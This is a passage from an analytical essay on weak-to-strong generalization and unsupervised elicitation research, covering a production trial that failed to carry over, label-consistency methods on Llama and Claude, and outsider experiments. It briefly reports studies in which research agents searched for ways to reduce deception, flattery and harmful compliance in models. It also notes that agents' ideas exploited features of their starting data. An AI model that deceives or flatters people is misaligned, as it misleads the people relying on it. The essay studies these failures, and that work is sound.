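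Poor elicitation is the explanation with the most direct support, because the researchers could see the weak preferences. It also matches what happened to the second method on code. That method depended on the strong model's judgements before training. Its description fits the method used in the production trial, although Wen and colleagues don't say the two are the same. If they are, the production failure repeated one already seen on the small pair.

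A method's need for strong initial preferences is hard to separate from overfitting to the models and data used in the search, because such a method will do well wherever those preferences happen to be strong. Wen and colleagues similarly conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and datasets the agents started from. They recommend searching on several datasets at once, which they had not done.

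There may also have been little room to improve. Wen and colleagues give no strong ceiling for the trial, so we can't tell how much of the gap the half-point difference closed. They also don't give the size of the noise, which could hide a real improvement of half a point or a small loss.

The Decoder's headline claim that the results "vanish" in production is too strong. The trial covered one method, with one way of asking for the model's preferences. It is a good reason to distrust a PGR from a pair of small models as a forecast for a production model. But it is very weak evidence on whether a production model can outperform a weak supervisor at all, since that question does not depend on this method.

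### A related method that did carry over

Anthropic got better results a year earlier with a method that uses no supervisor. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), including Burns and Leike, trained models on labels the models had produced themselves. They describe the approach as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization in which the researcher ignores the weak supervision.

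The method looks for a set of labels D that makes sense as a whole. It scores each candidate set by

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label after reading all the others, and I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labeled "true". The constant α balances the two. The search starts with eight random labels, then adds or revises one label at a time. It keeps every change that raises the score and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck.

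On public Llama models, these labels were almost as good for training as correct ones:

| Task | Student | Model's own labels | Comparison labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Judging truthfulness | Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the better reply | Llama 3.1 70B | 68.0% | 65.5% (one human's labels) |

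For the production test, the base version of Claude Sonnet 4 labelled 5,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers trained a reward model on those labels. They used that reward model to train an assistant by reinforcement learning, and trained a second assistant with a reward model based on Anthropic's human labels. A reward model built on Claude Opus 4 scored both assistants. They did equally well on average, but the one trained without human labels was better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

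This result makes Anthropic's explanation of the failed trial more plausible. Both projects tried to elicit preferences from Claude Sonnet 4, and this one elicited them well enough to train a competitive assistant. The projects asked in very different ways, and the failed method asked about each comparison separately. Wen, Ankner and colleagues had found that Llama base models often did no better than guessing when asked about one example at a time, even with a carefully designed prompt, but did well when each question came with many others that already had consistent labels. The two projects also used different preference data, though, which could also explain the different results.

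The earlier project tested its method on two sizes of open model before moving to a production model, whereas the April 2026 study went directly from a student with four billion parameters to Claude. On the truthfulness task, the earlier method fell moderately short of correct labels with Llama 8B and roughly matched them with Llama 70B, which is a good sign before moving to a larger model. The earlier team also adapted its method to long production examples before using it, so its success does not show that a method will carry over unchanged.

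Weak labels can still convey preferences that this method cannot discover. To test this, the researchers decided that the better of two poems was always the one containing the word "sun". Llama 70B could not discover this preference from the poems alone and did no better than chance. Labels from a weak supervisor that had learned the rule, even imperfectly, could have given the model some evidence of it.

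### Searching on larger models

Kirchner's next project had more encouraging results on transfer, but it studied a different problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. Public tests measured the behaviour directly, so no weak supervisor was involved.

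The agents developed their methods on open models with two to seven billion parameters. For each kind of behaviour, the researchers then applied one of the leading methods to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The improvement held in all ten cases, and in several the larger model came from a different developer. But even a factor of 4.7 is far smaller than the gap between a small open model and a frontier model.

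Chen and colleagues used three to five tests for each behaviour in their main experiments, and also found that methods did not generalize when the agents optimised for only one. The weak-to-strong agents had optimised for a single combined score on one task, so this finding gives some support to the view that their methods were overfitted to that task and pair of models.

Chen and colleagues ran new searches for much larger models instead of relying on transfer. They spent a week each on open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. They also had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The agent tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with roughly 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap between the checkpoint's safety score and a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's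 full alignment training, closed 72% of that gap.

The agent picked its winner using the same kind of automated audit that produced the 65%, so the comparison with the released model probably favors the winner. Chen and colleagues also note that they did not test whether the gains would last through extensive further training. Even so, the experiment shows that a company can search directly on a near-production model when each attempt takes few resources. Outsiders can't do anything comparable with a closed model. No later production trial of training on weak labels appears to have been published.

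### Developing on open models and verifying on frontier ones

Anthropic's practice suggests a middle position on the need for in-house models. Researchers would develop methods on open models, where experiments are cheap and others can repeat them, then test the most promising few on a frontier model before anyone relies on them. OpenAI's team did something similar within its own model family by holding out GPT-4 for a final test. OpenAI's confidence loss passed that final test, but Anthropic's method did not.

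Under this arrangement, researchers need a frontier model only for a few runs at the end, after they have discarded hundreds of failed ideas without it. A laboratory could offer those runs to outsiders without releasing the model, for example by training it with code they submit and returning the scores. It would also have to return the supervisor's score and the ceiling for the results to be informative.

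The weakness of this position is that researchers may reject ideas on small models that would work on a frontier model. The final test won't reveal the mistake, because it covers only the ideas they kept. Wen and colleagues report that methods based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed on their small models, and they suspect that some would work on more capable ones. OpenAI's confidence loss could have been rejected in the same way. To address this, researchers can also test some failed ideas at an intermediate size, which large open models now make possible outside the laboratories.

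### What an outsider could check

A researcher with a large open-weight model could test most of the explanations for the failed trial. Anthropic has released the environment, including its datasets, baseline methods and code.

The experiment that takes the least compute needs no training. The 0.78 method depends on how strongly a model prefers one reply to another before training, and a researcher can measure this by running the frozen model. Testing 1,000 comparisons with three prompt wordings and two reply orders would take 6,000 short runs. Repeating these runs on Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters would show whether preferences weaken with size, and repeating them on other preference datasets would show whether Anthropic's problem probably came from the data. The same set-up could also test the two ways of asking that Wen and colleagues did not try.

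The next experiments would change one thing at a time. One would replace the student with a 70-billion-parameter model and keep the original chat data, to test whether the methods depend on Qwen3-4B. Another would keep the small pair but use different data, to test whether the methods depend on HelpSteer. Both could include a ceiling model and report a PGR, which would show how much room there was to improve. The 0.93 method would be a sensible starting point, since its steps are public and it did better than the method Anthropic tried on Claude.

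Outsiders could also test on data with more realistic flaws. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tests ways of drawing knowledge out of a model without reliable labels, on datasets with realistic defects. Some contain a conspicuous feature unrelated to the truth, some have far more examples of one answer than of the other, and some include questions with no correct answer. The conspicuous features hurt every method tested, and the paper concludes that earlier results on clean datasets were probably too optimistic. It also warns that such failures could go unnoticed where people have no correct answers to check against. Results from most weak-to-strong experiments may also be too optimistic, because they use balanced, filtered data.

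A method that worked on Llama 3.1 405B might still fail on Claude because of Anthropic's private preference data or its training systems, neither of which a large open model can replicate. An outsider could show that a method still works when the student is a hundred times larger, and could find out which conditions the method needs, but only Anthropic can check whether Claude meets those conditions.
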